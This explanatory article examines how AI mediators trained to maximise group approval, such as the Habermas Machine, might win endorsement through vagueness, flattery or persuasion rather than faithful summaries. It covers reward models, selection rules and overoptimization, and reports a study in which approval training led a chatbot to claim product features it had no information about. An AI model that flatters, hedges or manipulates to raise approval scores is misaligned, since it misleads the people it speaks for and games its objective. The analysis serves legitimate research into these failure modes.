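# Do AI mediators trained for approval learn to flatter or persuade?

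## How does an AI mediator learn to write statements that people endorse?

An AI mediator is software that takes in the opinions of people who disagree and proposes a group statement they might all accept. The statement is typically a paragraph setting out their common ground on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Members of the group then rate or rank the statement by how much they agree with it, and this rating is their endorsement. Recent mediators use large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next word and can therefore write fluently on almost any subject.

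The developers of an AI mediator have to decide what counts as a good statement. The best-known systems choose, from many possible texts, the one that the group's members seem most likely to endorse. Approval differs from accuracy, and a statement might win approval by being vague, by flattering its readers or by nudging them towards a view they did not hold. How easily this can happen depends on where the system uses approval and how the developers measure it.

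The method comes from two Google DeepMind projects. In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) trained a language model with 70 billion parameters to write consensus statements for groups of four or five people in the United Kingdom. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) presented the Habermas Machine, which kept the basic design but added a round of written critiques and picked statements by a simulated election instead of averaging predicted scores. It is named after the theorist Jürgen Habermas, who, as its designers read him, held that agreement emerges when rational people deliberate under ideal conditions.

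Critics have objected to both the name and the aim. In *Towards Automating Deliberation?* (2025), Palomo Hernández argues that the design overstates how desirable agreement is and reduces participants to writing and grading opinions in private. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reviews Volpe's related complaint that Habermas never argued for steering deliberation towards consensus.

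Newer projects address related problems. In some conditions of *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026), a GPT model reads 100 participants' statements and picks one that people of diverse views could accept; in others it writes a new one. The prompt states the aim of broad acceptability. The system in *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026) talks with each party before a negotiation, and *Agora* (2026) has people practise finding consensus with AI personas, scoring a statement's quality separately from its popular support. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) point out that a Habermas Machine could also be built from prompted chatbots such as Gemini, ChatGPT or Claude. Unlike these prompted versions, the original DeepMind systems each learned from the recorded ratings of well over a thousand participants.

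### One session, step by step

In a Habermas Machine session, about five people take part online for roughly an hour, which is enough time for three questions. They communicate only with the system and never with one another, an arrangement known as caucus mediation, and they know that an algorithm writes the statements. Participants record their positions on all three questions before the first one begins and after the last one ends, so the researchers can see whether their views changed.

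For each question, participants have five minutes to write their opinion privately in 10 to 200 words. The system turns the opinions into candidate statements, predicts how each member would rank them, and combines the predicted rankings to pick a winner. According to *habermas machine*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong that draws on the paper's supplement, the system repeats this process until it has four statements to show. Participants rate each statement for endorsement and quality, then rank all four by agreement. A second election, using these real rankings, picks the group's statement.

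In the critique round that follows, each participant writes a short private comment on the winning statement. The system uses these comments, the original opinions and the first winner to produce revised statements by the same process, and participants rate and rank the new statements. Finally, they choose between the first winner and the revised winner (they preferred the revised one about two times in three) and answer a short survey on whether their views have changed.

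*habermas machine* describes a session on compulsory voting. The winning first statement said that compulsion might have benefits but mostly opposed it, and proposed that the government invest in non-coercive ways of raising turnout, which no participant had suggested. The wording changed only in minor details after the critiques. By the end, four of the five participants held that the government should not fine people who fail to vote, and the fifth still disagreed. The example shows that the machine can propose its own compromise for the group to approve, as well as summarise participants' views.

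The 2022 sessions were simpler, with no critiques and no vote. Participants rated a blunt "position statement" (for instance, that we should lower the speed limit on roads), then wrote their opinions. They then rated candidate statements one at a time on two seven-point scales, one for agreement and one for quality. They rated every candidate twice so that the researchers could exclude people whose two ratings differed too much. About a third of the participants in the training data failed that test.

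### The generator learns from quality ratings

Both systems have a generator trained to write candidate statements and a reward model trained to predict how much a given person will like each one. The two learn from different ratings, which matters for any claim that the mediator learns to please people.

The generator starts as an ordinary pretrained model, Chinchilla in both projects. Bakker and colleagues prompted it to write statements, collected participants' ratings, and then fine-tuned it, which means they continued its training on the statements rated highly for quality. The paper's main text gives the cut-off as an average of 6 out of 7, but its appendix gives a threshold of 5 for the training examples, which worked best of the five the team tried. By the second round, this had yielded 3,880 examples. *habermas machine* reports the same cut-off of 5 for the later system, over three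 rounds of roughly 5,000 examples each.

Bakker and colleagues asked participants to judge whether a statement was clear and coherent and justified its position, regardless of whether they agreed with it. They left agreement ratings out of this step because they wanted the generator to keep producing a range of stances for the later selection step to choose from.

Approval still influences the generator's training. Bakker and colleagues acknowledge that people may rate a statement's quality by how much they agree with it, in which case the high-quality examples are partly just the popular ones. Their data suggest that the two ratings overlap only partly. When the system silently left some members' opinions out of its input, those members agreed with the resulting statement less than the others did, by 0.47 of a point on the seven-point scale, but their quality ratings hardly differed. Approval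 also affects which examples are available for training. From the second round on, participants saw only candidates that the reward model had ranked first, so the generator's later examples had been selected for predicted approval before anyone rated their quality.

Even so, neither team used reinforcement learning, the common technique of adjusting a model's weights to raise its reward score directly. A generator trained this way could learn to use whatever phrasing scores well. The DeepMind systems mostly apply the reward score to texts after the generator has written them.

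### The reward model learns who agrees with what

The reward model takes the question, one participant's written opinion, and one candidate statement, and outputs a single number that estimates how much that participant would agree with the statement. To score a statement for a group of five, the system runs the model five times, once per opinion.

The training data are comparisons. In 2022 each participant rated six candidates for agreement, which gives up to 15 pairs, and the researchers kept only pairs whose ratings differed by more than one point. That left 10,434 pairs over two rounds. The later system used rankings of four statements, again broken into pairs. For each pair, training adjusts the model so that the statement the person preferred gets the higher score. *habermas machine* names the rule behind this in the later system, the Bradley–Terry model, which turns a gap between two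 scores into a probability:

$$P(\text{person prefers A to B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores of the two statements for that person. Equal scores give a probability of 50 per cent, and a lead of one point gives 73 per cent.

Learning from real participants seems to have helped. Tessler and colleagues' reward model, which had 1.4 billion parameters, predicted people's rankings better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger model that they only prompted. The comparison dates from 2024, and a newer general-purpose model might do better.

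The system therefore maximises predicted approval, and its predictions can be better for some people than for others. Tessler, Evans and colleagues warn that a reward model may be less accurate for members of underrepresented groups or for people who struggle to put their views into words. The group statement would then drift towards the views of more articulate participants. Bakker and colleagues also suspect that a fairly homogeneous pool of participants inflated agreement overall. In the main 2022 evaluation, only about half of the rounds had at least one member on the opposite side of the question from the rest.

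### Choosing one statement for the group

Approval enters mainly when the system selects a statement, through a method called best-of-n selection. The generator writes a batch of candidates, the reward model scores each one for each person, and the system keeps the candidate that does best for the group. The 2022 system drew 16 candidates. *habermas machine* gives 16 for the later system too, while Tessler, Evans and colleagues use 32 as their example. With a larger batch, the system has more candidates to choose from, so the approval scores have more influence over the result.

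Selecting statements for approval increases agreement, though in the 2022 system fine-tuning on quality contributed more. In that system's regression results, fine-tuning raised the odds of a higher agreement rating by about 49 per cent over a prompted model, and selection raised them by about a further 13 per cent. On topics absent from training, the two figures were closer, at roughly 42 and 30 per cent. For the Habermas Machine, by contrast, Tessler, Evans and colleagues report that the reward model and the simulated election together contributed most to high endorsement.

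Five predicted scores do not yet make a group decision, and the system needs an aggregation rule to combine them. Bakker and colleagues took theirs from welfare economics. If $u_i$ is the predicted agreement of person $i$ in a group of $n$, the welfare of a statement is

$$\text{welfare} = \left(\frac{u_1^{1-\alpha} + u_2^{1-\alpha} + \cdots + u_n^{1-\alpha}}{n}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

The parameter $\alpha \ge 0$ sets how strongly the rule penalizes inequality. At $\alpha = 0$ the formula is the plain average, which economists call utilitarian. At $\alpha = 1$ the outer exponent would require dividing by zero, so the rule uses the geometric mean instead, which is associated with the mathematician John Nash. This is the $n$-th root of the product of the scores, so one low score pulls the result down. As $\alpha$ grows towards infinity, only the lowest score counts. This is the max-min rule,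 associated with the philosopher John Rawls, who judged arrangements by how they treat the worst-off.

An invented case shows how the rules part ways. Suppose three people have these predicted scores for three statements, on a scale where 4 is neutral:

| Statement | Predicted scores | Average | Geometric mean | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7, 7, 2 | **5.33** | 4.61 | 2 |
| B | 6, 6, 3 | 5.00 | **4.76** | 3 |
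| C | 4, 4, 4 | 4.00 | 4.00 | **4** |

The average ranks A first, though one person rejects it, because the other two love it. The geometric mean ranks B first, and the max-min rule ranks C first, which no one likes or objects to. Bakker and colleagues used the average for their main results, but in live groups the choice of rule made no reliable difference to people's ratings.

All of these rules assume that one person's 6 means the same as another's. Bakker and colleagues adopted that assumption for simplicity, but the training does little to justify it. Comparing one person's ratings with each other determines only the gaps between that person's scores, so adding ten points to every score for one participant would leave all the predicted preferences unchanged. The same statement would still have the highest average, but the lowest score might now belong to somebody else, which could change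 the max-min winner. Tessler, Evans and colleagues raise the more practical worry that participants can gain influence by exaggerating when strength of feeling counts.

The Habermas Machine avoids the problem by ignoring the sizes of the scores. It converts each person's predicted scores into a ranking and combines the rankings using the Schulze method, a form of ranked-choice voting. The method first compares every pair of statements by counting how many people rank one above the other. A statement that beats every other one wins outright.

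Sometimes no statement beats every other one head to head, because the majority preferences form a cycle. Suppose that, of nine people, six prefer X to Y, seven prefer Y to Z, and five prefer Z to X. The Schulze method compares chains of pairwise wins, where a chain's strength is the size of the smallest majority in it. X beats Y directly with strength 6, while the only chain from Y back to X runs through Z and has strength 5, so X ranks above Y. X also ranks above Z, because the chain from X to Z through Y has strength 6 and Z's direct win over X has strength 5. X therefore wins, and the narrowest majority, the five people who preferred Z to X, is overridden.

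Tessler and colleagues chose a rule of this kind because it is independent of clones, meaning that near-identical candidates do not split the vote. Suppose six people in ten favour one statement and four favour another. If the first appears in two almost identical versions, a count of first choices might give each version three votes, and the less popular rival would win with four. A generator that draws 16 texts from the same five opinions is likely to produce such near-copies all the time. They also chose the rule because it resists strategic voting, a reason that *habermas machine* reports from the supplement. The drawback is that a ranking does not record how strongly people feel, so someone who finds a statement slightly worse than its rival counts the same as someone who finds it intolerable.

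### What the participants were asked

Every number in the selection step derives from participants' answers. In the Habermas Machine experiments, participants rated their endorsement by answering "do you personally agree with this statement?" on a seven-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". They also ranked the statements by agreement. Under the 2022 instructions, participants likewise reported how much they agreed or disagreed.

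The question is about the reader's own view, not about whether the statement accurately describes what the group thinks, including where its members differ and how strongly. A participant can sincerely agree with a statement that omits everyone else's objections, or disagree with an accurate report that most of the group holds a view she rejects. The quality scale doesn't measure this accuracy either, since a clear and well-argued paragraph may still misdescribe the group. Tessler and colleagues did ask outside raters whether statements were fair summaries of the opinions when evaluating the finished system, but they didn't use the answers to train the generator or the reward model. They also acknowledge that some people may endorse a statement they don't fully agree with because they think the process was fair.

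A statement can rank first on predicted agreement and still misrepresent what participants said, as in an example that Bakker and colleagues drew at random from their 2022 model's statements on divisive questions. Three participants were asked whether to lower the speed limit on roads. One wanted to keep the higher limits but reduce some of the lower ones, such as 30 miles an hour in built-up areas, and enforce them better. Another said yes, citing pollution and road deaths. The third thought the limits were mainly fine. The model's top-ranked statement, out of 16 candidates, said that speed limits "are currently appropriate" and called for stricter enforcement near schools and more public education about the effects of driving too fast. Two of the three participants had asked for at least some limits to come down, and none had mentioned education. One example cannot show how often this happens.

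## Why could a higher approval score mean a less faithful statement?

The speed-limit statement ranked first of 16 on predicted agreement, but that ranking does not show why people would agree with it. The statement might come close to what they think. They might also agree because a call for more public education is hard to oppose, because the statement makes their opinions sound sensible, or because its arguments changed their minds. Each of these reasons would produce the same number on a seven-point scale, so an endorsement-maximizing objective, meaning any training or selection rule that favours the statement with the highest predicted endorsement, rewards them all equally.

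### Four routes to a high rating

A statement *fits* a person when it expresses what that person already thinks, including the reasons and limits they gave. Designers want ratings to rise because statements fit better, and there is evidence that this happens. Members whose opinions the 2022 system had left out agreed less with its statements, but they should have agreed just as much if the text had appealed to people only by being pleasant or well written. However, a statement can fit four members closely and leave out the fifth, so a good fit with most readers does not guarantee faithful representation, which is an accurate account of what the whole group thinks and where it disagrees.

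*Vagueness* is wording that people can accept while disagreeing about what it implies in particular cases. "Speed limits should suit the road" would satisfy both the participant who wanted lower limits and the one who thought the limits were mainly fine. Vagueness raises ratings by removing anything to object to, and the incentive to be vague grows with the size of the group. Suppose each member independently has a one-in-ten chance of objecting to a concrete proposal. The chance that nobody objects is 59 per cent in a group of five, but only about one in 38,000 in a group of 100. Tessler, Evans and colleagues warn that optimizing for endorsement in large groups might produce short, bland statements. A general statement is accurate if the group shares only a general aim, but unfaithful if it hides a conflict between specific views that people gave.

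*Sycophancy*, or flattery, means telling people what they like to hear even when it is less accurate. A mediator might praise the group's thoughtfulness or describe a weakly argued opinion as a widely shared concern. Flattery is harder in a group than with one user, because praise for one side can irritate the other. The system scores the same text for every member, so compliments to the whole group are the most likely to raise the total.

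*Persuasion* raises a rating by moving the reader's opinion towards the statement. It is hard to detect because the reward model learns to use the opinion a person wrote before reading a statement to predict the rating they gave afterwards. If they changed their mind in between, the training data record only that someone with the original opinion agreed with the statement. Bakker and colleagues did not train their model to promote any view, but they acknowledge that a system capable of persuasion could learn to present arguments manipulatively. Persuasion by good arguments is an ordinary part of deliberation, but the resulting statement may be a poor account of what people thought when they were asked.

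A high rating may combine several of these. Bakker and colleagues write that they do not know exactly why participants preferred their system's statements. Participants also rated the selected statements "excellent" for quality more often, so the statements may have been better written in general, though quality ratings may partly reflect agreement.

### An example with five people

Suppose a town asks five residents whether to close its high street to cars. Three want it closed and two do not. A mediator has three candidate statements:

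- A is the majority's policy: close the street to cars.
- B is a concrete compromise: close it at weekends, with access for deliveries and disabled drivers.
- C is a vague formula: the high street should work well for everyone who uses it.

The table gives invented ratings on a scale from 1 to 7. The last two rows show altered versions of the statements, and the last three columns correspond to the three welfare rules described earlier.

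| Statement | Ratings | Average | Geometric mean | Lowest rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, majority policy | 7, 7, 7, 3, 3 | 5.40 | 4.99 | 3 |
| B, compromise | 6, 6, 5, 4, 5 | 5.20 | 5.14 | 4 |
| C, vague formula | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5 |
| C with flattery | 5.5, 5.5, 5.5, 5.5, 5.5 | 5.50 | 5.50 | 5.5 |
| A with persuasion | 7, 7, 7, 5, 5 | 6.20 | 6.12 | 5 |

Among the three original statements, A ranks first by average, B by geometric mean, and C by the max-min rule. A also wins under pairwise voting, because three of the five residents prefer it to each rival. The vague statement, C, therefore wins under only one of the four rules, max-min, which gives the most protection to the least satisfied person.

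Now suppose the mediator opens C with a sentence praising all five residents for their care and good sense, and this raises every rating of C by half a point. C now has the highest average, geometric mean and minimum, although it contains no more information about the high street than before. Any increase above 0.4 points would have been enough for C to win on the average, and an increase of about 0.15 would have been enough on the geometric mean.

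Pairwise voting is less sensitive to the change. The three residents who gave A a 7 still prefer it to the flattering C, so A beats C by three votes to two. But flattery moves C past B. B led C by two votes to one before the change, with two residents indifferent, and C leads B by three votes to two after it. If the generator had never written A, the flattering text would have won the ranked vote too.

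Persuasion has a larger effect. Suppose the mediator adds arguments to A that raise the two opponents' scores from 3 to 5, perhaps by describing towns where trade grew after a closure and leaving out those where it fell. The average rises to 6.2, the highest in the table, and this version also wins on the geometric mean and in pairwise voting. The flattering C still wins only under the max-min rule, by 5.5 to 5. Yet the statement omits the two opponents' original case against the closure.

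The statement could also have received the same ratings of 7, 7, 7, 5 and 5 by fitting the opponents' opinions better. For example, the mediator might have added a promise of parking nearby that met their actual objection. A system that records only the ratings would treat the two versions as equally good.

Real batches of candidates may not offer such clear choices. That may be why the choice of welfare rule made no reliable difference in the 2022 groups.

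### When the incentive affects what people read

The example shows how the scoring rule would reward an unfaithful text. That incentive changes what participants read only if the generator writes such texts, the reward model scores them highly, and selection is strong enough to bring them to the top.

Best-of-n selection can only choose from texts the generator has produced. Suppose the system picks the best of 16 texts, and the reward model always ranks flattering ones first. If one in a thousand of the generator's texts is flattering, participants will see a flattering text about 1.6 per cent of the time. The figure rises to 15 per cent if one in a hundred is flattering, and to 81 per cent if one in ten is. Selection can therefore make flattery the system's normal behaviour even when only a tenth of the generator's texts are flattering, though very rare flattery stays rare.

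Training can also make a habit such as flattery more common, because the 2022 generator learned partly from statements that the reward model had selected. If the reward model scored flattering statements higher, more of them would reach participants, and those that people also rated as well written would become training data for the next generator. Fine-tuning on quality instead of agreement limits this effect but does not remove it.

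The reward model learns only from differences between candidate statements, so it can learn to reward flattery only if some candidates are more flattering than others. Bakker and colleagues excluded near-ties from the training pairs, which would also remove many pairs in which flattery was the only difference. But pairs in which flattery had widened a one-point lead to two would remain, and the model could learn to reward flattery from those.

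Reward models for general chatbots have learned preferences of this kind. *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, an online analysis of such a model's internal features, tested answers to a question about the capital of France. Adding the irrelevant pleasantry "Thank you. No problem!" to the correct answer raised its score considerably, and the score fell when the analyst switched off the feature that responded to the phrase. This is a single example from a model trained for a different task. A mediator's reward model also receives the participant's opinion as input, so it can learn from something more relevant.

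Tessler and colleagues found that another superficial feature, the length of a statement, influenced participants' endorsements, rankings and quality ratings. Their system's statements averaged 126 words and human mediators' averaged 105, though people still endorsed the system's statements more after the researchers adjusted for length. A reward model trained on such ratings could learn to favour longer text whether or not the extra words described the group any better.

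### When predicted approval outruns real approval

A reward model predicts people's judgments imperfectly, and choosing too aggressively by its scores can make the results worse even by those judgments. Researchers call this reward-model overoptimization, a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

An early and influential measurement comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Human ratings were too expensive for the number of tests needed, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters and treated its scores as the truth. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 comparisons. The researchers used most of them to train smaller "proxy" reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, then optimized texts for the proxy's score and tracked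 how the gold score changed.

The gold score first rose and then fell as optimization continued. For best-of-n selection, the curve followed

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where $R$ is the gain in gold score, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants that depend on the proxy. The quantity $d$ is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the selected texts have shifted from what the generator would write without selection. The gain peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ and is back to zero at twice that distance. The researchers settled on this formula using batches of up to 1,000 candidates, and it then correctly predicted the results for batches of up to 60,000.

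Larger proxies and more training data gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies did little better than chance. Bakker and colleagues' 10,434 pairs are well above that number, though the tasks differ and many of the pairs come from the same few ratings.

Later studies have found the same pattern in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods that train a language model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. The formula Gao and colleagues had fitted to reinforcement learning also described these methods well, with GPT-4's judgements used in place of the gold score. Correcting for length during training did not solve the problem and may have made it worse. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length. The Habermas Machine's reward model has 1.4 billion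 parameters, which is small by current standards.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how the amount of preference data limits the benefit of optimization. They modelled the true scores of possible responses as draws from a bell curve and proved that the average gain over the unselected generator can be no more than

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

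Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the true scores, $K$ is the KL divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons in the training data, and $p$ is the share of possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. Once that is the data term, further optimization cannot raise the limit and risks exploiting the proxy's errors. In the experiments, a 70-billion-parameter gold model supplied up to 300,000 comparisons, and the predicted relationship explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation.

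### Approval is not faithfulness

In these studies, the gold score stands for what people would really prefer, so the studies measure the gap between predicted and real approval. A mediator has a second gap, between real approval and a faithful account of the group. A perfect reward model would close the first gap, but the flattering C would still beat the compromise in the example above, because the ratings there were assumed to be people's real ones.

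Gao and colleagues describe a simple case that helps show when selection would make a statement less faithful. In it, a score is the sum of something valuable and some unrelated noise, both normally distributed. Choosing the highest score selects for both, in proportion to their variances. For a mediator, the score would be the sum of how faithful a statement is and how much it pleases people for other reasons. If faithfulness has four times the variance of pleasing wording, and the two are unrelated, four-fifths of the gain from selection comes from faithfulness. The score rises by more than faithfulness does, but the chosen statement still tends to be more faithful than the average candidate.

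In the same model, faithfulness falls as approval rises only when the more pleasing candidates also tend to be less accurate, and when pleasing wording varies enough to outweigh the differences in accuracy. Suppose pleasing wording has twice the standard deviation of faithfulness and the two have a correlation of −0.8. The most approved of 16 candidates then scores about 2.4 units above average on approval and 0.8 units below average on faithfulness.

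Vagueness is the most likely of these routes to create a conflict between approval and faithfulness. Stating a disagreement makes a statement more accurate but gives some readers a reason to rate it lower, whereas a compliment can be added to an accurate summary without removing anything from it. The outcome for a real mediator depends on how these qualities vary across its candidate statements.

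### How far 16 candidates can shift the output

Best-of-$n$ selection keeps the text with the highest group score from a batch of $n$ draws. If a share $u$ of the texts that the generator might write score lower than a particular text, that text wins when the other $n-1$ draws all score lower, which has probability $u^{n-1}$. Any of the $n$ draws could be the winner, so selection multiplies the text's original probability by $nu^{n-1}$. In a batch of 16, the highest-scoring text becomes 16 times as likely, while a text in the middle of the ranking becomes about 2,000 times less likely.

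The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this multiplier over the texts that win, which works out as

$$\text{KL} = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The result is in nats, the natural-logarithm counterpart of bits. The formula is exact if no two texts can tie, and otherwise gives an upper limit. It gives 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.8 nats, for the 16 candidates in the 2022 system, and about 2.5 for the 32 that Tessler, Evans and colleagues use as an example. Much higher values require very large batches. It takes 1,000 candidates to reach about 6 nats and 60,000 to reach about 10.

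In Aouad and colleagues' model, doubling the batch from 16 to 32 adds little, because it raises KL from 1.8 to 2.5 nats and the largest possible average gain from 1.9 to only 2.2 standard deviations. Whether a mediator has enough data to support even this much selection depends on how well its comparisons carry over to new questions. Their rule of thumb is that KL should grow in step with $\ln(pM)$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $p$ is the share of possible responses that are relevant to a given question. With 10,434 comparisons, that comes to about 9 nats if every possible response is relevant to every question, but only 1.8 if about one in 1,700 is. The relevant share could be small, because each session brings a new question and new opinions.

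These figures understate the selection in a full Habermas Machine session, because participants vote among four such winners. If their votes always matched the predictions, this would equal choosing the best of 64, or about 3.2 nats, before the critique round begins.

Best-of-n can make a text at most $n$ times as likely, but reinforcement learning has no such built-in limit because it changes the generator itself. Each step starts from the result of the last, so a phrase that the original model almost never produced can become its usual opening. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the KL divergence from the original model grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, whereas for best-of-n it grows with the logarithm of $n$. Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, but in these experiments it had much the same effect as stopping training early.

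Best-of-n is not necessarily safer at every level of optimization. Gao and colleagues caution against using KL to compare it with reinforcement learning, because much of the KL in reinforcement learning comes from changes that affect neither score. At equal proxy scores, the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning eventually reached a higher gold score. A mediator that picks from 16 candidates has the advantage of stopping early, at a known limit.

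### What selection added in practice

Bakker and colleagues tested the effect of selection by comparing their full system with a version in which the same fine-tuned generator wrote only one statement. In the main test, 530 participants rated statements without knowing which version had produced them.

Selection raised agreement slightly, with a regression coefficient of 0.12 (p = 0.011). This is the 13 per cent rise in the odds of a higher rating mentioned earlier, and the standard error implies a plausible range of roughly 3 to 24 per cent. On topics that the training data had not covered, the coefficient was 0.26 (p = 0.0002). These ratings came from real people, so the 16-candidate system had not been optimized so heavily that selection lowered actual approval.

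The effect on unanimity looks larger. On questions that had initially divided the group, every member at least somewhat agreed with the statement in 40.8 per cent of rounds with selection and 31.9 per cent without it, though the margins of error overlap slightly. The figure for a prompted model with no fine-tuning was 33.8 per cent, so fine-tuning alone does not seem to have increased unanimity. In the high-street example, the vague formula would count as a success on this measure, but the majority's policy would not.

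Selection appears to matter more in the Habermas Machine than in the 2022 system. Tessler, Evans and colleagues say the simulated election contributed most, but they give no figure for this. The data behind their claim came from 1,692 participants in 349 groups, over 1,047 rounds of deliberation. The difference from 2022 may be because the later system learned from 2,110 people, while the earlier one learned from the 1,028 whose ratings the 2022 team considered reliable enough to use.

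Results in individual sessions can also go against the average. *habermas machine* describes a session on compulsory voting in which participants compared statements from four versions of the system. They preferred the full system's statement in the first round, but after the critiques they preferred the statement from a fine-tuned model that used no simulated election.

Both ablations measured endorsement, so neither can show which of the four routes produced the gain. To find out, outside judges would have to compare the accuracy of selected and unselected statements from the same generator. The outside judges in Tessler and colleagues' study compared the system's statements only with those written by human mediators. They found no significant difference in how fairly the two sets of statements summarized participants' opinions, even though participants endorsed the system's statements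 more.

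## Does seeking approval make the statements vague?

Maximizing endorsement could make a mediator's statements vaguer, but vague statements don't necessarily win more approval. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test so far in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*. They expected ambiguous statements to win broader support and found that they did not. However, they used existing statements, so the result may not hold when a system searches many drafts for the most popular one.

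### Reasons to expect vague statements

Tessler, Evans and colleagues, who designed the Habermas Machine, consider its statements informative in groups of about five but warn that they could become bland in larger groups. They add that a statement drawn from 1,000 opinions would be hard to check, even for whether it rests on opinions the model invented. One remedy they suggest is to work in layers. A thousand residents would sit at 100 virtual tables of ten, and the mediator would look for common ground at each table, then among clusters of ten tables, and finally among the clusters.

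Suppose again that each person has a one-in-ten chance of objecting to a concrete proposal. A table of ten then has a 35 per cent chance of accepting it unanimously, while a group of 1,000 has almost none. With a layered process, the tables could therefore still agree on concrete statements. But the upper layers work from the tables' statements instead of the residents' opinions, so a detail that is left out at a table is unlikely to reappear further up.

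People who try to raise a predicted approval score sometimes use vague wording too. In *Agora*, 44 students drafted policies on the minimum wage and on whether companies should favour domestic applicants. A language model predicted how much each of 90 interviewees would support each draft, and the students with the most popular policies earned a $50 bonus. Some students could hear the interviewees explain their views, while the rest saw only the spread of predicted support. Both groups raised average support from about 50 per cent to between 70 and 75 per cent.

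In interviews afterwards, a student who had seen only the scores described "adding more and more words that kind of mask the meaning" of the policy. Another student, who had heard the interviewees' reasons, concluded that it seemed better to say less. Yet when a language model graded the policies for specificity, the two groups' policies scored almost the same, at 1.57 and 1.68 out of 3. Every student was trying to win support, so the study cannot show whether doing so made the policies vaguer.

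Evidence from general chatbots is mixed. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) examined reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the reward score reflects people's preferences. They use "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech that is indifferent to truth. They include empty rhetoric, which is fluent language without substance, and weasel words, such as "many experts say", which avoid a firm, checkable claim. They report that this training made several forms of bullshit worse, notably paltering, the use of true statements to mislead. In a separate test of five chatbots on political prompts, weasel words were the most common form.

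In their most detailed experiment, however, approval training made a model less cautious. A small language model acted as a shopping assistant for customers who wanted a particular product feature. When the assistant had no information about the feature, it expressed uncertainty 62 per cent of the time before the training and 10 per cent afterwards, while the share of answers claiming that the product had the feature rose from 21 to 85 per cent. The model's internal probability estimates suggested that it had not become much more confused about the facts, but its answers no longer followed those estimates.

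Hedging could win more approval from a group than from a single user, because a single user is happiest with a firm yes, while five people who disagree may have no firm answer in common. The result on political prompts fits that idea, but Liang and colleagues tested finished chatbots, so it cannot show that approval training caused the hedging. A language model also judged which answers counted as bullshit. Its judgments usually matched the majority view of human raters, but those raters agreed only weakly with one another.

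### Measuring ambiguity by what a statement permits

A statement can sound exact and still be ambiguous. If a rule says new offices must reach net-zero emissions by the day they open, a developer and a climate campaigner may disagree about whether buying carbon offsets is enough. Dong and colleagues therefore measure how much raters disagree about whether a statement permits a particular case. The raters set aside whether they like the statement or the case.

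If $x$ is the share of raters who think the statement permits a case, the disagreement on that case is

$$d = 4x(1-x)$$

Two raters picked at random would give conflicting answers with probability $2x(1-x)$, which is at most one half. Doubling this probability gives each case a score from 0 to 1. With ten raters, a case scores 1 if they split five to five, 0.36 if they split nine to one, and 0 if they all agree. A statement's ambiguity score, which the researchers call DELTA, is the average of these scores over all the cases.

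In the high-street example, suppose ten raters apply the compromise (close the street at weekends, with access for deliveries and disabled drivers) and the vague formula (the street should work well for everyone who uses it) to three proposals. The numbers are invented.

| Proposal | Compromise: raters who say it permits this | Disagreement | Vague formula: raters who say it permits this | Disagreement |
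|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close at weekends, with the agreed access | 10 of 10 | 0 | 6 of 10 | 0.96 |
| Close all week | 1 of 10 | 0.36 | 5 of 10 | 1 |
| Keep cars every day and widen the pavements | 0 of 10 | 0 | 8 of 10 | 0.64 |
| **Average (DELTA)** | | **0.12** | | **0.87** |

The raters might unanimously dislike the compromise, and it would still score 0.12, because they know what it would mean in practice.

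Some statements neither permit nor forbid a case. For instance, a ban on using AI for homework does not clearly cover a student who uses AI to quiz herself. Dong and colleagues therefore ask each rater whether the statement permits the case and, separately, whether it prohibits it. Yes then no counts as 1, no then yes as 0, and no to both as one half. In the formula, $x$ is the average of these values.

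DELTA can therefore give the same platitude very different scores. Suppose a statement says that the high street matters to the town. If every rater says that it permits all three proposals and prohibits none, it scores 0, the same as a perfectly clear rule. If every rater says that it neither permits nor prohibits them, it scores 1. So DELTA is a good measure of wording that people interpret differently, but an unreliable measure of blandness, which Tessler, Evans and colleagues fear in large groups.

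Collecting enough human judgments would be expensive, so the researchers mostly simulated them. One language model wrote the cases and invented about 30 raters with opposing interests, and another answered for the raters. The first model was shown pairs of statements and had to write proposals that would satisfy one statement but violate the other, which focused the proposals on the points where the wording mattered. One oddity of the simulation was that a rater for a British question about prison numbers was a homeowner in Michigan who worried about her property tax.

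To check the method, Dong and colleagues wrote 20 university speech policies, ranging from a narrow ban on inciting imminent lawbreaking to a declaration that the university "affirms its commitment to truth". For each policy, 30 American adults, split equally among Democrats, Republicans and independents, judged 20 real campus controversies. The simulated and human scores had a moderate rank correlation of 0.48. When a language model was asked directly how ambiguous each policy was, its answers matched the human scores much less closely.

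Direct ratings did even worse on statements that the researchers designed to mislead them. The researchers wrote ten policies that sounded vague but produced agreement on cases, and ten that sounded concrete but divided people. The simulated raters put all ten policies that produced agreement at the unambiguous end, while the direct ratings nearly reversed the order. Because the test was built to expose the weakness of direct ratings, it does not show that the researchers' own method would do well on statements designed to mislead it.

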